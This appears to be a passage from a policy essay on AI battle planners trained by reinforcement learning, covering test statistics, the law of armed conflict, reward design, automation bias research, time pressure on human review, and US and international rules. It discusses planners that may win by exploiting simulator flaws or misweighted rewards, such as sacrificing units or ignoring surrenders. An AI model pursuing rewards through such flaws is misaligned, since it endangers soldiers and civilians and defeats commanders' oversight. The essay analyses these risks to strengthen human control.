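The order to attack the bridge would look the same on the screen whichever of these causes lay behind it:

| Why the agent chose the attack | Should the commander accept it? | A check the staff could run |
|---|---|---|
| It draws the enemy reserve away from the ford | Possibly | Remove the attack and see whether the reserve reaches the ford |
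| The reward function deducts too little for a lost company | Only if the commander would pay the same price | Retrain with a larger deduction |
| The simulated reserve reacts more slowly than a real one | No | Compare its speed with intelligence on real units |
| The company's fate hardly affects the score | No | Hold the company back and see whether the result changes |

A test record does little to separate these causes, because a planner with an excellent overall record may have made the decision that matters most here only a few times. Suppose the planner sacrifices a unit in 2 per cent of its missions. A test of 200 missions would produce about four such cases. Even if experienced officers judged all four sacrifices justified, testers could conclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that no more than 53 per cent of the planner's sacrifices are unjustified. To lower that limit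 to 5 per cent, they would need 59 justified sacrifices in a row, which would take about 2,950 missions.

The commander needs a military reason for the order, not an account of which network weights produced it. If the staff remove the northern attack from the simulation and casualties at the ford triple because the enemy reserve arrives, they have found such a reason: the attack keeps the reserve away from the ford. This may not be why the agent chose the attack, but the staff can explain it to the company, compare it with what they know of the enemy and watch for signs that it no longer applies.

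If the enemy reserve is slower in the simulation than in reality, the staff's check will repeat the agent's mistake. But the staff now have a specific claim about the enemy to investigate, which they lacked when they saw only the order.

### What the law asks of those who plan attacks

The law of armed conflict places few limits on the risks that commanders may ask their own soldiers to take. If there are no civilians near the bridge, ordering a company into an attack that will probably destroy it can be lawful, even if the order is hard to justify. The legal case for requiring reasons for the order is much stronger if there is a village beside the bridge.

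The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding. The protocol places its precautionary duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so they apply to staff officers as well as to whoever fires the weapon:

- Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one.
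- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify targets, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, giving warnings where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Proportionality requires the commander to know what an attack is for. If shelling around the bridge is likely to kill five villagers, the commander has to weigh their deaths against the advantage of attacking there. A commander who does not know whether the attack is a feint, an attempt to capture the bridge or a mistake cannot judge that advantage. The planner's success in earlier missions cannot substitute for this knowledge, because the law requires the commander to assess each attack individually.

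The law does not necessarily require a faithful explanation of the network. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A commander could meet that standard with a sound estimate of the harm and the advantage, regardless of how the software worked internally.

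Reliability also matters legally. Ethik und Militär's *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* explains that if a weapon is too unreliable or unpredictable, its users may be unable to direct it at a specific military objective, as the law requires. With a planning aid, people still choose and direct the attack, so the aid's errors cause unlawful harm only if the staff fail to catch them.

### Duties that are hard to turn into rewards

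Designers can write some legal limits into a planner, such as a mask that blocks attacks on hospitals on a list of protected sites. But a person's legal protection can change within seconds, and a simulator may not represent the change. AGAMOTTO's agent earned points for killing enemy soldiers and none for accepting a surrender. Nothing in that reward function would discourage attacking a person who has surrendered, which is a war crime.

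Proportionality is harder still, because it compares two things that have no common unit. Suppose designers score each plan by its military advantage and deduct a fixed number of points for every civilian death they expect:

| Plan | Military advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Score at 0.2 points per death | Score at 1 point per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the north bridge | 10 | 2 | 9.6 | 8 |
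| Attack the south bridge | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Bomb a command post in a town | 40 | 25 | 35 | 15 |

If the agent has to attack one of the bridges, the lower deduction makes it choose the one where two civilians are likely to die. Additional Protocol I requires attacking the other bridge when the objectives offer a similar advantage. The higher deduction corrects this, but the agent would still choose bombing the town over attacking either bridge.

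A deduction above about 1.2 points would make the south bridge the best choice, but it would not determine whether bombing the town was lawful. That depends on what the command post is doing that day and whether attacking with another weapon or at another hour would spare the neighbours. An expected toll of 25 deaths also doesn't show whether 25 people will almost certainly die or there is a 5 per cent chance that 500 will.

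Discounting also distorts decisions by giving less weight to later harm. If an attack cut off a town's water and people died 500 decisions later, their deaths would count for almost nothing at AGAMOTTO's discount factor. Lawyers disagree about how far an attacker must consider such delayed effects, but few would accept that a training setting should decide this.

Many precautions are also missing from the agent's list of actions. The TigerClaw agent, for example, cannot warn residents, send a drone for a second look or ask for a smaller bomb. People have to take these precautions before and after the agent makes its proposal, and to do so they have to examine the proposal properly.

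### How people treat automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when better information contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students who had only the gauges missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

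Professionals also make errors by relying too much on automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in 1998 and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. A rule that the commander remains responsible may therefore do little by itself to make the commander check the system.

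Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) studied a task closer to command in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people matched targets with units that could fire on them, using aids with higher or lower reliability. Good advice made them faster. When the more reliable aids were wrong, those that recommended an action reduced accuracy more than those that only organised the information. This complicates the case for tested reliability, because a strong record may make people worse at catching the remaining errors.

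*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Brief training could therefore lead officers to rely too much on AI, although the study tested members of the public.

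In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants in a simulated drone-strike task identified people as enemies or civilians and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their identifications in most of those cases. Giving some weight to a second opinion was reasonable because the images were brief and ambiguous, but the robot's opinions contained no information about who was an enemy.

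Evidence from military staffs is more limited. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, in which a team of staff-course students used Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran the language model GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked for a solution and received a plan that ignored resource limits. The players noticed the flaw after 30 minutes, but one still deferred to the tool because "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

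Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is far weaker than the models of late 2026. In another exercise that month, Army strategists settled on a much less aggressive policy than the model had first recommended, so officers don't always defer to the model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when they were demonstrably wrong. That range is second-hand, and the rate could be quite different for staff reviewing a battle plan.

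Seeing the reasons for a recommendation can help people reject bad advice in some conditions. Researchers including Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory had 30 people direct a group of uncrewed vehicles with the help of an agent that recommended one of two plans (Mercado and colleagues, 2016). When the agent displayed its reasoning and uncertainty, participants were better at accepting its good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones, and took no longer. But the researchers wrote this agent's reasons in advance, while an RL planner's reasons have to come from a method that may get them wrong.

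It is also uncertain how much human review improves decisions overall. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Staff who review the plans of an AI that plans better than they do might therefore lower average performance, though their review could still be worthwhile if it prevented rare disasters. Experiments that report only averages cannot show whether it would be. The Australian Army Research Centre found no evidence yet that even a simpler aid, software that labels objects in images, improves soldiers' ethical decisions.

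### When there is little time to check

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, because AI reduces the time available to intervene, according to Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing followed months of controversy over AI-assisted targeting in the US war with Iran. Published accounts of that targeting describe Maven and the language model Claude, but none links it to a battle policy trained by RL.

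Short deadlines were a problem long before these systems. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They formally controlled the launch but had little chance of discovering the error.

A planner can create the same difficulty by producing proposals faster than officers can check them. If it revises its orders every two minutes and an officer needs ten minutes to check a revision, one officer can check only one revision in five. The War College team needed 30 minutes to find a fault in a single plan.

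A headquarters could respond by asking for fewer revisions, or by sending people only the orders where a mistake would do the most harm. It could also have the staff approve limits in advance, such as closed areas and maximum losses, and let software enforce them. The commander would then exercise judgement before the battle instead of during it. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, wants people to verify every lethal action, especially where civilians may die. If verification takes longer than the situation allows, the headquarters would have to give up some of the speed it bought the system for.

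### Plans people would not have thought of

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, which had trained partly by RL, played a move against Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first thought was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000 games. AlphaGo won the game and the move became famous, but a human supervisor with a veto might well have blocked it.

Armies also want surprising plans. Wood and colleagues describe Gamebreaker, a DARPA programme launched in 2020 that used AI to search commercial wargames for imbalances and exploitable rules, in the hope of finding strategies that commanders might overlook. Such a search can find a brilliant manoeuvre or a flaw in the software, and in either case the resulting winning plan looks strange.

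A human check on an agent's strange plans is useful only if it draws on information the agent did not have. Rejecting every strange plan removes much of the agent's advantage, accepting them all provides no protection, and approving half by guesswork leaves the same share of bad plans among those approved. The staff could, for example, try out the unusual step with a small force. They could also run the plan in a separately built simulator, because a plan that works in two independent simulators is less likely to depend on a fault in one of them.

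### Whether the US rules cover decision aids

The main US policy on military autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system, as Breaking Defense reported when it was released.

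Software that finds or prioritises targets can fall under the directive if it is part of a weapon system, but separate planning software that proposes a river crossing to a commander's staff probably does not. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring more decision software under the directive.

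In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision aids. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the existing weapon categories as routinely confused and in need of tightening.

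The deadline passed on 3 September. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the reviews under Directive 3000.09 as current and linked to the 2023 text, so that version was probably still in force. They distinguish three US checks: a legal review of whether a weapon has any lawful use, the directive's senior-level policy review, and test and evaluation. Because retraining can change a model faster than officials can review it, Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies during development. Before an RL planner is trained, such an adviser could question the penalty its reward function assigns to losing a company of soldiers.

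Trump's memorandum applies to all AI used for national security, including planning aids. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. It does not mention explainability. This puts current US policy, as written, closer to those who would accept tested reliability in place of explainability, although the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for "traceable" AI that the relevant personnel understand.

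The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes speed. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Learned battle planners could fit into two of the strategy's seven leading projects. One covers AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the kill chain, and the other covers faster AI-enabled simulation. The strategy also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law, which could include some testing rules.

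US targeting doctrine may be moving in the same direction. Bloomberg examined internal documents on the doctrine's revision, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, relayed Western reports that people initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine describes a possible shift to systems in which AI does so under human control.

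Congress may add firmer rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The draft would require human supervision, ways to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also have the Pentagon's independent test office check systems against adaptive enemies, although the proposed budget would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

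A useful record of an RL agent's decision would include the agent's inputs, the exact version of its policy and its estimate for each option. Investigators could then replay the decision, even if they could not fully explain it. Whether developers will have to keep such records depends on the final law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the whole defence bill on 8 December, and such negotiations can change or remove provisions that a committee approved.

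### Rules and statements outside the United States

| Rule or statement | Does it cover planning aids? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, through the people who plan attacks | Binding |
| NATO's principles, 2021 | Yes | Political commitment |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not if they are exclusively military | Binding law that exempts them |
| REAIM summit documents, 2023 to 2026 | Yes | Not binding |
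| UN resolution 79/239, 2024 | Yes | Not binding |
| China's position paper, 2021 | In general terms, with specific demands about weapons | Not binding |

NATO's six principles for AI cover both sides of the dispute: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its members agreed that AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but did not specify how much understanding is appropriate when nobody can fully explain an AI planner's choices.

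The EU AI Act requires the designers of high-risk civilian systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, whoever makes them. A company selling route-planning software to both an army and an ambulance service could therefore have to follow the Act's rules only for the ambulance version.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) deal with military AI as a whole. The United States and China both supported the first declaration, at The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the 2024 document from Seoul. At A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending supported the summit's document, but neither the United States nor China signed it. A separate US-led declaration from 2023 expressly includes decision aids and calls for training to reduce automation bias. None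 of these documents is binding.

The UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The resolution also asked for governments' views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, a category that includes planning aids. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

In a 2021 position paper, China called for military AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and for people to keep control of weapon systems and be able to stop them at any time. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement specifies how closely a Chinese or American officer must examine a conventional battle plan that software has proposed.
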